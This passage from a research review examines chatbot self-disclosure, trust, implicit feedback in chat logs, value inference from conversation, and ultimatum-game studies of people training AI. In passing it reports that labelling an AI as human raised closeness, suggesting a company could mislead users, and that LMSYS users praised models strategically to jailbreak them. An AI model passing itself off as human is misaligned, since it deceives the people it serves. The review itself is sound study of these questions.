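| Woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

When the counsellor had a robot picture, students felt closest to it when it described someone else's pain, and the gain disappeared when it described the pain as its own. When it had a woman's photograph, they felt closest when it claimed the experience for itself. Jang and colleagues think that a machine's claim to deep feeling conflicts with people's belief that machines can't feel, and that a human face reduces the conflict. Students did not find the robot's confessions inappropriate, so inappropriateness doesn't explain the drop. The peak in closeness is less certain because the researchers removed 21 suspicious responses from the group that produced it, which averaged 4.21.

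Trust ratings followed a similar but weaker pattern. They measured confidence in the counsellor's professional skill, which differs from all three expectations relevant to disclosure. Students also replied by clicking ready-made answers, so the experiment could not test whether any version of the counsellor would have led them to reveal more.

Beliefs about who is speaking also mattered in the two experiments reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). The 492 participants had online exchanges in which the responses came from either a person or a language model. In emotionally engaging conversations, the AI's responses produced more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. Its advantage seemed to come from how much it disclosed about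 itself. A company could therefore make people feel closer to its chatbot by misleading them into thinking it is human.

### Promising to forget

People confide in strangers on trains partly because they will never meet again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tried to reproduce this with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 127 American adults to one of two versions and had them chat with it twice, about a day apart. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. The other called itself a companion that would remember it, and displayed the first day's chat above the second. In one session, the chatbot asked about loneliness and lost relationships, and in the other about films, sport, music and cooking.

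When the emotional questions came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the "stranger" than to the companion (5.9 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). When the lighter questions came first, the difference in comfort was not significant, and people enjoyed the emotional session more with the companion. A day of talking about films and recipes seems to have made the companion's emotional questions less intrusive, much as social penetration theory would suggest.

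Greater comfort did not clearly change what people said. Both groups rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7, which left almost no room for either group to score higher. People wrote more to the stranger, about 84 words a session compared with 71, but the difference was not significant. The researchers did not read the messages, so they can't say whether the extra words were more revealing.

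The study had no trust questionnaire, and the two versions differed in more than memory. The stranger also said that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement, so its introduction encouraged two kinds of trust. Some participants commented that they liked knowing their words would not become gossip, and others liked not being judged. One person who talked to the companion thought it was getting friendlier but "just harvesting some info". Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, the study could not show whether the promise to forget put people at ease or the promise to remember made them wary.

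Such a promise creates a trade-off for preference learning. If people speak most freely when they expect the chatbot to forget, a company that keeps the promise can use what they say only within that conversation. Ruth might get better advice about the studio job that evening, but she would have to mention her debt again the next time she asked about money.

### Does trust lead to disclosure, or disclosure to trust?

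Trust could make people disclose more, or disclosing could make them trust more. Each could also increase the other: Ruth might mention her manager, find the reply considerate, and then trust the chatbot enough to mention her debt. Loneliness or some other factor could also produce both, since lonely people may be keen to talk and inclined to think well of whatever they talk to.

*When AI chatbots understand emotions* (Peng, Qian and He, 2026) analysed 352 survey responses and linked disclosure to "acceptance", defined as a sense of trust, safety and being understood. Its statistical model assumed that acceptance leads to disclosure. But confiding in a chatbot might also make people feel accepted, and a survey can't separate these possibilities.

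To test whether trust causes disclosure, researchers need to vary trust at random and then examine what people reveal. Cox and colleagues came close, but they changed more than one kind of trust, and the two versions differed clearly only in how people felt about the chats, such as their comfort and enjoyment. In Lee's experiment, the small-talk groups reported more trust overall, with a gap already visible at the end of the first week, and their answers to the sensitive questions became more revealing than the others' in the second. This fits the idea that trust came first, but small talk could also have affected trust and disclosure separately. One student felt it was "my responsibility to answer its questions seriously" because the chatbot had shared its own thoughts, which sounds more like obligation than trust.

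Some evidence also suggests the reverse, that disclosure builds trust. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which a chatbot asked people either small-talk questions or deep, personal ones. People opened up in response to the deeper questions, and this disclosure reportedly led them to see the chatbot as more responsive to their needs, which is close to believing that it has their interests at heart. However, the researchers randomised only the questions, not the disclosure, so the chatbot may have seemed more caring because it asked thoughtful questions, whatever people answered.

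This evidence makes it plausible that trust and disclosure affect each other in a loop, but no experiment has tested the whole loop. A better test would measure each kind of trust separately before the first conversation and several times afterwards. It would also need facts that researchers can check independently, since a longer or more emotional answer isn't necessarily more honest.

### Feeling safe and being safe

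Users learn whether a chatbot will judge them much faster than they learn whether their messages stay confidential. Ruth will know within seconds if a chatbot scolds her for her debt, but she may never find out if the company shares her messages with a data broker, so she learns little about confidentiality from weeks without trouble.

Suppose Ruth thinks at first that there is a 20% chance the company is careless with data. Suppose also that she has a 5% chance of noticing a problem in any month if it is careless, and no chance if it is careful. After a month in which she notices no problem, she should put the probability that it is careless at (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8), or about 19%. She should be only slightly more confident in its privacy, even if the conversations have made her feel much safer.

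The experiment by Cox and colleagues is an example of the gap between what people believe about their data and what happens to it. The "stranger" chatbot promised not to remember, but the researchers logged every message for debugging and to count words. They had ethics approval and did not inspect what people wrote, so the risk to participants was probably small. But one participant believed the promise, and said they felt able to be honest because their thoughts "were not collected and saved".

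In the privacy calculus, a false sense of safety leads people to disclose when they shouldn't. If friendly conversation lowers Ruth's estimate of the risk from 10% to 5% while the real risk stays at 10%, she will mention her illness for a benefit of 3 and an actual expected harm of 4. Mistaken distrust can also harm her. If a company cut the real risk to 1% by deleting sensitive messages but Ruth still believed it was 10%, she would keep withholding her illness and the chatbot would keep giving her advice that ignores it.

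## What do chat logs and user feedback reveal about what people want?

If Ruth never mentions her illness, a chatbot can't take it into account, but the company can still record how she reacts to advice that ignores it. She might object, rephrase the question, say thanks or close the window. Developers search such records for signs that a response satisfied the user, which can help them train better models, and for clues about the user, which can help them tailor later answers. Chat logs appeal to developers because people writing about their own affairs aren't trying to give a researcher the right answer. But users still write only what they are willing to tell the chatbot, and they rarely explain their reactions.

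### Finding feedback in ordinary messages

Most chatbots have buttons for rating a response, but *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and notes that these users often hold extreme opinions. Researchers therefore look for implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a user's ordinary messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines this feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users had free access to a GPT model in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors test and compare models, so it contains more odd cases and ill-defined tasks.

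The method first pairs each response with the user's next message, which may contain a reaction to it. An AI classifier then reads the whole conversation and gives each of these messages one of six labels. Suppose Ruth has asked for an email to her manager requesting a four-day week.

| Label | Counts as | What Ruth might write next |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Positive | "Perfect, thank you." |
| Rephrasing | Negative | "Write a polite email asking to work Monday to Thursday." |
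| Pointing out a problem | Negative | "That's not what I meant." |
| Correcting a problem | Negative | "I want to keep my salary. Take out the pay cut." |
| Asking for missing information | Negative | "Can you add which day I'd have off?" |
| No feedback | Neither | "What can I make with lentils?" |

Developers can then train a model to make praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. Or they can have a stronger model rewrite the responses that drew complaints and train on the new versions.

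The labels are far from reliable. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations by hand and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Their AI classifier, GPT-4o-mini, caught only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback.

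Researchers also disagree about how often people give feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, and it classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The hand-labelled sample is small, which may explain part of the gap, but the two teams also interpret similar messages differently. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as a complaint. Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as "positive engagement", on the theory that users ask more when a response has interested them. Ruth might ask which day she would have off because the email was incomplete, as the first approach suggests, or because it was useful, as the second could suggest.

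### Interpreting praise and complaints

Praise is rare, and it can be a poor sign that an answer was good. Liu and colleagues used an automated tool to score the toxicity of requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and a random sample. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

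In LMSYS, many of the users who praised the model did so strategically, to encourage it to go further as they tried to "jailbreak" it, or talk it out of its safety rules. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, so the praise may more often have been a sincere reaction to a good answer.

Peng and colleagues built a reward model, WildReward, from user reactions in WildChat and found that users often complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a request. The researchers call these complaints noise, but a user who complains about a refusal probably did want the answer. The complaint may therefore be an honest report of a preference that the developer has decided not to satisfy.

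The team used an AI model to find such cases and corrected 572 of them, in a final set of about 186,000 examples. Changing how it treated these few complaints greatly affected the finished reward model. In a test with sensitive requests, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal 90% of the time with the correction and 29% without it. But in a test with harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer only 72% of the time with the correction, compared with 97% without it.

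Because people rarely say thank you, Peng and colleagues also had to find additional positive examples. They got many by counting relevant follow-up questions as positive. They also reclassified a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message containing positive feedback within two turns of it. This added about 12,300 examples, increasing the positive set by 29%. The researchers checked 20 of the reclassified messages and agreed with the new label in 90% of cases. WildReward's positive examples therefore depend heavily on assumptions about people who never said they were satisfied.

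WildReward does not use the Bradley–Terry model, because a user in an ordinary chat sees one response and has nothing to compare it with. Each reaction instead gives the response a grade, y, from 1 to 4: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. The researchers discard whatever remains in the neutral category. For a new response, the model estimates the probability that the grade would be above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these to 1:

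R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the mean of the model's predicted grades. The scores are meant to be comparable across questions, whereas Bradley–Terry training only requires the model to rank answers to the same question.

The results suggest that these reactions contain useful information despite the uncertain labels. On a test designed to catch reward models that prefer attractive style to correct content, the larger version of WildReward was right 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of the eight conventional reward models. It did worse than most of them on another standard test. Reactions from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model, even with the same amount of data. A company that learned mostly from its heaviest users would lose some of this benefit.

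None of these methods can learn much from people who stay silent. Ruth may stop replying because the advice solved her problem, or because she has given up on it. To correct for the missing reactions, a developer would need some idea of why people stay silent.

Some complaints also require more disclosure than others. Asking for a shorter email reveals almost nothing, but to explain why the studio job won't work, Ruth would have to mention her debt or her illness. If she would rather not, she might write "thanks, that's helpful" and leave. A classifier would then count her as satisfied. So feedback may be least complete on the advice that depends most on private facts. It's impossible to tell from the logs how often this happens, because a polite goodbye looks the same whatever the reason for it.

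### Does the feedback improve models?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training models. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to users' requests, sometimes showing it the original response and the user's complaint, and trained smaller models on the new responses. They tested these models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exercises written for testing, and WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the results for one model, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data.

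| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Towards praised responses and away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New responses to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New responses to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best score on the short exercises and the worst on the realistic ones. Simply promoting praised responses and discouraging criticised ones barely helped on the short exercises and lowered scores on the realistic ones. The researchers suggest that requests in WildBench, the realistic test, already specify what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

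Wang and colleagues had more success with complaints. They started with nearly 89,000 WildChat conversations, of which an AI model had classed 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. For each response that had drawn a complaint, their model wrote a new one with the complaint in view and was then trained to prefer the new version. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Another method, which treated responses that had satisfied users as the ones to imitate, lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. These results show that complaints can help on realistic requests, but they don't prove that complaints are more informative than praise, because the methods differ in other ways too.

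Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback seems unhelpful mainly because of how researchers measure improvement. They had two models revise responses that had drawn 1,000 real complaints, once with the user's complaint included and once without. Another AI model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

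The researchers then gave an AI judge both revisions and asked which was better. In cases where, according to the first check, only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Further tests suggested two reasons for these low rates: judges were less accurate on problems they could not have fixed themselves, and they favoured improvements in style over corrections to content.

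This could explain part of the earlier result, since Liu and colleagues also used AI judges, and feedback did worst on the harder benchmark, where questions are more likely to be too hard for the judges. However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual responses and trained no models, so they have not shown that feedback would have won with a better judge.

The estimate of the benefit also has weaknesses. It measures whether a revision did what the user asked, which favors a model that can read the request. For the real complaints, the AI's judgments of whether a revision had fixed the issue agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted known errors in good answers. Feedback helped there too, raising the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78%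 for the smaller. It is therefore fairly clear that feedback helps, but the figures for real complaints are rough.

Even a vague complaint helped the smaller model. On a subset of the planted errors, telling it only that something was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to 60%, while telling it how to fix the problem raised the rate to 81%. Ruth might also get better advice by writing "that won't work for me" without saying why. The improvement would probably be smaller, though, because a model can find a planted error by rereading its answer, but Ruth never mentioned her illness in the conversation.

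Before running these tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside complaints that reflected one person's needs. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, which other people asking for pasta may not want. An AI model classified only 47.9% of complaints as ones that should change the answer for all future users, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. Roughly half of the complaints therefore revealed more about the person than about the quality of the response. Training one model on all of them would mix up different people's preferences, but discarding the personal half would lose much of what users had disclosed about themselves.

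### Inferring values from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues tried to build a picture of a whole person from everyday conversation with a companion bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to chat like a curious good friend and bring up new topics, but their instructions did not mention values. They recruited 20 participants through personal and professional networks and required them to chat for at least 40 minutes in total. On average, participants chatted for more than three hours over 24 days and sent 159 messages.

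In interviews afterwards, participants read an AI's answers to five questions, written on their behalf. One question was about the responsibilities of wealthy people, one was about whether community or individual freedom matters more, and three were ones the participant would use to judge a potential friend. The AI wrote four answers to each question: one based on the person's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on random values, and one meant to express the opposite of their views. Without knowing which was which, participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers converted the average ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%.

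| Basis of the AI's answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Their questionnaire scores | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite views | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

These percentages measure resemblance, so 77% doesn't mean the AI was right about 77% of a person's values. Answers based on random values still scored 51%, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone. Answers based on the chats scored clearly higher, but their lead over those based on the questionnaire is too small to mean much with 20 people.

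The AI also learned from the chats how each person writes, and participants were rating style and opinion together. One participant recognised "the exact words" she would use. An answer could have seemed more like her, then, without representing her views any better. The questionnaire version lacked this advantage because the AI wrote it from just 19 numbers.

The AI matched people's own questionnaire answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random on the same six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the AI beat chance by only 13 and 20 percentage points.

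Its performance also varied between values. It was best at distinguishing people who cared more about humility or achievement from those who cared less. For independence of thought, it came within a point 75% of the time, but its kappa was 0.01, so it was hardly better than chance at telling participants apart. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a similar answer, because a guess close to that answer will be nearly right for most people.

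The AI tended to overestimate how much people valued directing their own lives and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The researchers suspect it picked up this tendency from its training data. The conversations may also have contributed, since only 6% of the topics the AI extracted from them concerned culture.

Several participants complained that the AI read too much into what they happened to say. It concluded that one man didn't care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. The AI gave wealth a 2, but he gave it a 5. When a woman joked that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", the AI inferred, with a stated confidence of 95%, that avoiding shame was extremely important to her. She rated this a 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Another man teased the chatbot to get interesting reactions, and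 the AI took this as a sign that he wanted power over people.

The people in these examples hadn't hidden or misreported anything. They had talked about lunch, shyness and a chatbot, and the AI inferred lasting values from remarks that weren't meant to express any. They might have said more if they had trusted the AI more, but that would have prevented this sort of mistake only if what they added corrected it.

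### Problems with the questionnaire

Questionnaire answers, the standard of comparison so far, also contain errors. One participant admitted misreading some questions about leadership, which the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale, and thought she would answer more decisively, as the AI had, if she took the questionnaire again. A third struggled with the statement that it is important for her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Her score may reflect her reaction to the wording as much as the value she places on stability.

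The researchers told people to describe themselves as they were, not as they would like to be, but some may still have flattered themselves. One man thought his chats revealed a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of. If he was right, the AI's answer could have been closer to his real preference than his own answer was, but the comparison would still have counted it as an error.

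Other answers may have been unreliable because people had no settled view. One participant found that the AI did best on the questions where he had felt that "this one depends", and another said she changed her mind about some issues. Participants' answers to the three questions about independence of thought were barely consistent, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. The AI could hardly have predicted those answers well even if it had understood each person perfectly.

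When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their questionnaire and 5 preferred the AI's. This supports the questionnaire, though participants may have recognised their recent answers in the chart. Their later opinions are weaker evidence, because reading the AI's explanations changed how some of them saw themselves.

The two charts may therefore differ because the person never raised a subject in the chats, gave a flattering answer on the questionnaire, or hadn't made up their mind, or because the AI drew the wrong conclusion. More conversation might bring up a missing subject, but a flattering answer calls for a different way of asking. A single agreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

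### Values or style

A person's choices can be honest and complete and still support more than one explanation. Suppose Ruth compares several pairs of financial plans, and each time chooses a formally written plan that protects her income over a riskier one written informally. Her choices fit a preference for safety and a preference for formality equally well, so a chatbot would have to guess whether she would prefer a safe plan written informally or a risky plan written formally.

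In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on problems of this kind. Each model saw a fictional user's choices between AI tools, in which a value such as avoiding harm always appeared with a surface feature such as formal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an option with the value or one with the feature. On average, the models chose the option with the preferred value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Ruth's case, a model performing at that average would recommend the risky, formal plan about seven times in ten.

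The average was about the same whether the models had seen 5 choices or 40, which makes sense because every additional example fitted both explanations. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on surface features. Explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%. They did well when the researchers told them which value each option expressed, which suggests that their main difficulty was recognising the value.

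The test is deliberately harsh, since values and styles rarely match so perfectly in real life. It also has no single correct answer, because some people do choose between tools by how formal they sound, and the examples didn't rule that out. The low score shows which interpretation the models defaulted to when the evidence was ambiguous. The models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

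If they do make the same assumption, Ruth could correct it by explaining her choices, but she would have to say why she needs the income. A user with nothing to hide could explain in a sentence, while someone who distrusts the chatbot would have to keep making choices and hope that it inferred the reason.

### Stated motives and logged conversations

Logs can also show that people use chatbots differently from how they say they do. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personas such as fictional characters and simulated partners. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their chatbot in their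 own words. A smaller group of 237 also donated 4,664 chat sessions, and they sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of them.

Some people probably hid their real motive, since admitting that one uses a chatbot for company can be embarrassing. But much of the gap could exist even if everyone had answered honestly.

The survey question let people choose only one of companionship, productivity, entertainment and curiosity. Someone who mainly wanted entertainment but also liked having a sympathetic listener would have had to leave out the second motive. The first round showed that these uses often overlap, so when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed the users again about a year later for *Living with AI Companions*, they asked people to rate each purpose separately.

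The 11.8% is also a share of people, while the 80.3% is a share of sessions. Suppose one donor has 18 sessions, all seeking support, and two others have one session each about something else. Support then appears in 90% of the sessions but involves only a third of the donors. The people who donated chats may also have differed from the four in five who did not. Those with the most private conversations had the most reason to refuse, which would make the true gap larger, but donors may equally have been unusually attached to their chatbots.

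Role-play makes the conversations harder to interpret. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions and dark or taboo scenarios in 30.7%. A user whose character weeps over a dead comrade may want comfort or just be writing a story. The researchers acknowledge that what looks like companionship can be part of the fiction. An AI system that inferred preferences from these sessions could mistake a character's wishes for the user's.

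Some people's motives may also have changed after they answered honestly. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Someone who started using a chatbot for entertainment and later used it for company would have answered the first survey accurately.

Even clear evidence in a chat log that someone sought companionship would not establish that they would endorse this use on reflection. In the 2026 study, people who stayed more socially involved with chatbots reported lower well-being, and the difference was mainly associated with spending less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and loneliness could have caused the chatbot use rather than resulted from it. If some users would rather see their friends more, a system that learned only from their chats would still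 infer a strong preference for talking to the chatbot.

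## Do people change their answers when they know an AI is learning from them?

When Ruth asks a chatbot about the studio job, her message may also become training data for a later version of it. If she knows this, she might hold back more, or write partly with that version in mind. Something like this happened in 2016, when Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to write racist and antisemitic posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recall this case and ask whether people who don't want to cause trouble also behave differently when an AI is learning from them.

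### The ultimatum game

The researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total. The game therefore measures how much money someone will give up to refuse unfair treatment.

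The final analysis of the first experiment included 213 participants. Each played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with what the researchers described as another participant. In each round, the proposer offered the participant between $1 and $6 out of $10. Treiman and her colleagues counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. In every round, the training group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI".

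The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group, while the two groups accepted fair offers at similar rates. People responded similarly whether the offer came from an AI or a person.

This could have been self-interest. At the end, each participant received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised 15% in the later session. If the chosen round had a $2 offer, accepting it would have earned the participant 10 cents. But if rejecting it taught the AI to offer $4 instead of $2, the participant would earn 30 cents more in the later session.

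Treiman and her colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three groups. They told 127 people that they would meet the AI they had trained, told 107 that only other participants would meet it, and told 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, at about the same rate. The hope of getting better offers later can't explain why the second group did so, unless they expected other participants to train a fair AI for them in return. TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the research, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were again very similar, which counts against that explanation too.

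The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The published statistics imply that the gap in accepting unfair offers was about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about two thirds in the second, although the designs were nearly identical. Rejecting every unfair offer also cost a participant very little, an average of 5 cents if each amount came up equally often. People accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the researchers leave open whether anyone would train an AI to be fair if it cost them a lot.

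Another possible problem is that only the training groups saw the picture of a webcam, which might have made them feel watched. People who feel watched may try to look principled, so the extra rejections could partly reflect social desirability bias. The experiments can't separate this bias from the effect of knowing that an AI is learning.

### When the training stops

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same basic design. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who thought they were training an AI changed how they played to make the AI fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit.

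The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before kept playing in the same altered way. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. But people may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or they may have decided during the first session that low offers were unacceptable, in which case the training task would have changed the preference it was supposed to record.

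These results make it harder to collect a clean sample of ordinary behaviour. A company that asks people to train a model on Monday can't assume that their choices on Tuesday are natural, because the training may still affect them.

### Intuition or calculation

In the experiments described so far, the AI was learning to make offers, so a calculating participant had some reason to reject low ones. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers, which they or other participants would make in a later session. Participants who would face the AI again therefore had some reason to accept low offers, so that it would learn to accept low offers from them.

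| What the AI will do later | If the participant accepts $2 now | If the participant rejects $2 now |
|---|---|---|
| Make offers to the participant | $2 now, but probably low offers later | Nothing now, but perhaps better offers later |
| Respond to the participant's offers | $2 now, and an AI that settles for little | Nothing now, and an AI that holds out for more |

When people will later make offers to the AI they are training, accepting low offers earns them more both now and later. Suppose Ruth accepts $2 out of $10 and the AI learns to do the same. In the next session, she can offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects the $2 and the AI learns to reject anything below $4, she gets nothing now and can keep only $6 later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculating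 what would earn them the most.

The result is strong evidence that people weren't calculating their financial gain, but weaker evidence that they were acting on intuition. A rejection could come from a flash of annoyance, but it could also come from someone thinking carefully and concluding that an AI shouldn't reward stingy behaviour, even at some cost to themselves.

Participants rejected unfair offers in both roles, which also casts doubt on the idea that they were trying to help other people. An AI that has learned to make generous offers leaves the people it plays with better off, but one that has learned to refuse low offers leaves human proposers worse off, because they must either give it more or get nothing. Rejecting unfair offers in both roles fits a general rule, such as "nobody should accept a bad deal", better than it fits concern for whoever will meet the AI.

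### Reading the notice

Participants in these experiments could hardly have missed that an AI was learning from them. People who use a commercial chatbot usually learn this from a notice or policy that they may not read. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied the effect of reading such information. In their first experiment, some participants could choose whether their decisions would train an AI, and some could also choose to read about how it would use their data to play future participants.

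Most people agreed to the training, and most chose not to read the information about it. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and changed their behaviour about as much.

Reading the notice may have made people think about what the AI would learn, but people who choose to read a notice about data may also be more likely to object to a $2 offer. Randomly assigning who gets the option to read doesn't remove this difference, because people still choose whether to read. To isolate the effect of the information, researchers would have to compare everyone who had the option with everyone who didn't, or require a randomly chosen group to read the notice.

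Either way, the data mix two kinds of behaviour. Suppose a fifth of users read the notice and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 50%. The company will record a rejection rate of 54%, which describes neither group. If it redesigns the notice so that half of users read it, and the new readers also start rejecting 70%, the overall rate will rise to 60%. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign might conclude that the public had started to care more about fairness.

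### A distortion or an instruction?

Treiman and colleagues treat these shifts as a source of error. In their view, people show their ordinary preferences about splitting money when nobody mentions AI. Telling people that their choices will train an AI pushes those choices away from their ordinary preferences, so the AI learns a false picture of how people behave.

But people training an AI may be answering a different question. A father might cross the road on a red light when he is alone but wait for green when his daughter is with him. Both choices are sincere. Watching him alone is the best way to predict how he will cross tomorrow morning, but watching him when he knows that someone is learning from him is a better way to find out how he thinks people should cross. Participants in the ultimatum game may likewise accept $2 when only their own money is involved but reject it when they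 think the choice will set an example for a machine.

The choice would then be an honest report, because at that moment the person wants the AI to learn a fair rule. The developer would be wrong to read it as a statement about how much the person values $2. The kind of answer a developer needs depends on the developer's purpose. Paid raters who compare chatbot answers usually know that they are training an AI, and the company wants to learn how a chatbot ought to respond. But if a chatbot has to infer what Ruth wants for herself, the advice she would give to people in general could be misleading.

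This more favourable interpretation assumes that participants were thinking about how the AI would behave later, and they may not have been. According to WashU, the researchers didn't ask them about their motives. Kool suggested that the experiments may have just brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences." The version in which nobody would meet the AI supports this caution, because training it would have had no practical effect within the study. The behaviour also continued after training ended, which supports the same caution.

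The 2025 result makes it unlikely that people were misreporting for money, but they could have been either following a norm they would defend or reacting without much thought. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by asking participants separately how they would split the money themselves and how an AI should respond. Showing participants what the AI had learned and asking whether they approved would also help, and would come closer to measuring a considered preference.

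People may disagree about what to teach an AI, even when they have thought it through. The ultimatum game has an obvious standard of fairness, an even split. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give to a patient's age, how urgently they need a kidney and how long they have waited. If people with strong views on such a question changed their answers to teach an AI, while everyone else answered as usual, the AI would learn a rule skewed towards the views of those who tried to teach it.

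### From a bargaining game to a chat

A rejected offer is a simple signal, and the participant can easily guess what an AI might learn from it. It's much less obvious what a model would learn from Ruth's question about changing jobs. She might teach it something by praising or criticising a reply, but few of her messages would give her such a clear opportunity.

Another difference is that participants could teach the AI to be fair for a few cents, whereas Ruth will get worse advice about her own career today if she describes her situation inaccurately to influence a future model. Her influence would also be tiny, because ChatGPT alone had about 700 million users in August 2025. Participants in the experiments might reasonably have thought that their own choices would determine how the AI behaved. People do vote in elections where a single ballot is unlikely to matter, so some users might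 still try to influence a model, but they have much less practical reason to.

These differences suggest that ordinary users will seldom shape their messages to train the next general model. But users have much more influence over a chatbot's later replies to them. If the chatbot has a memory, a remark that Ruth makes today could affect the advice she gets next month. A chatbot with a memory is similar in this way to the systems that recommend songs and videos, and there is better evidence that people adapt their behaviour to those systems.

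### Adapting to a recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people use it differently depending on how they think it learns. The 657 people in the final sample listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay each song.

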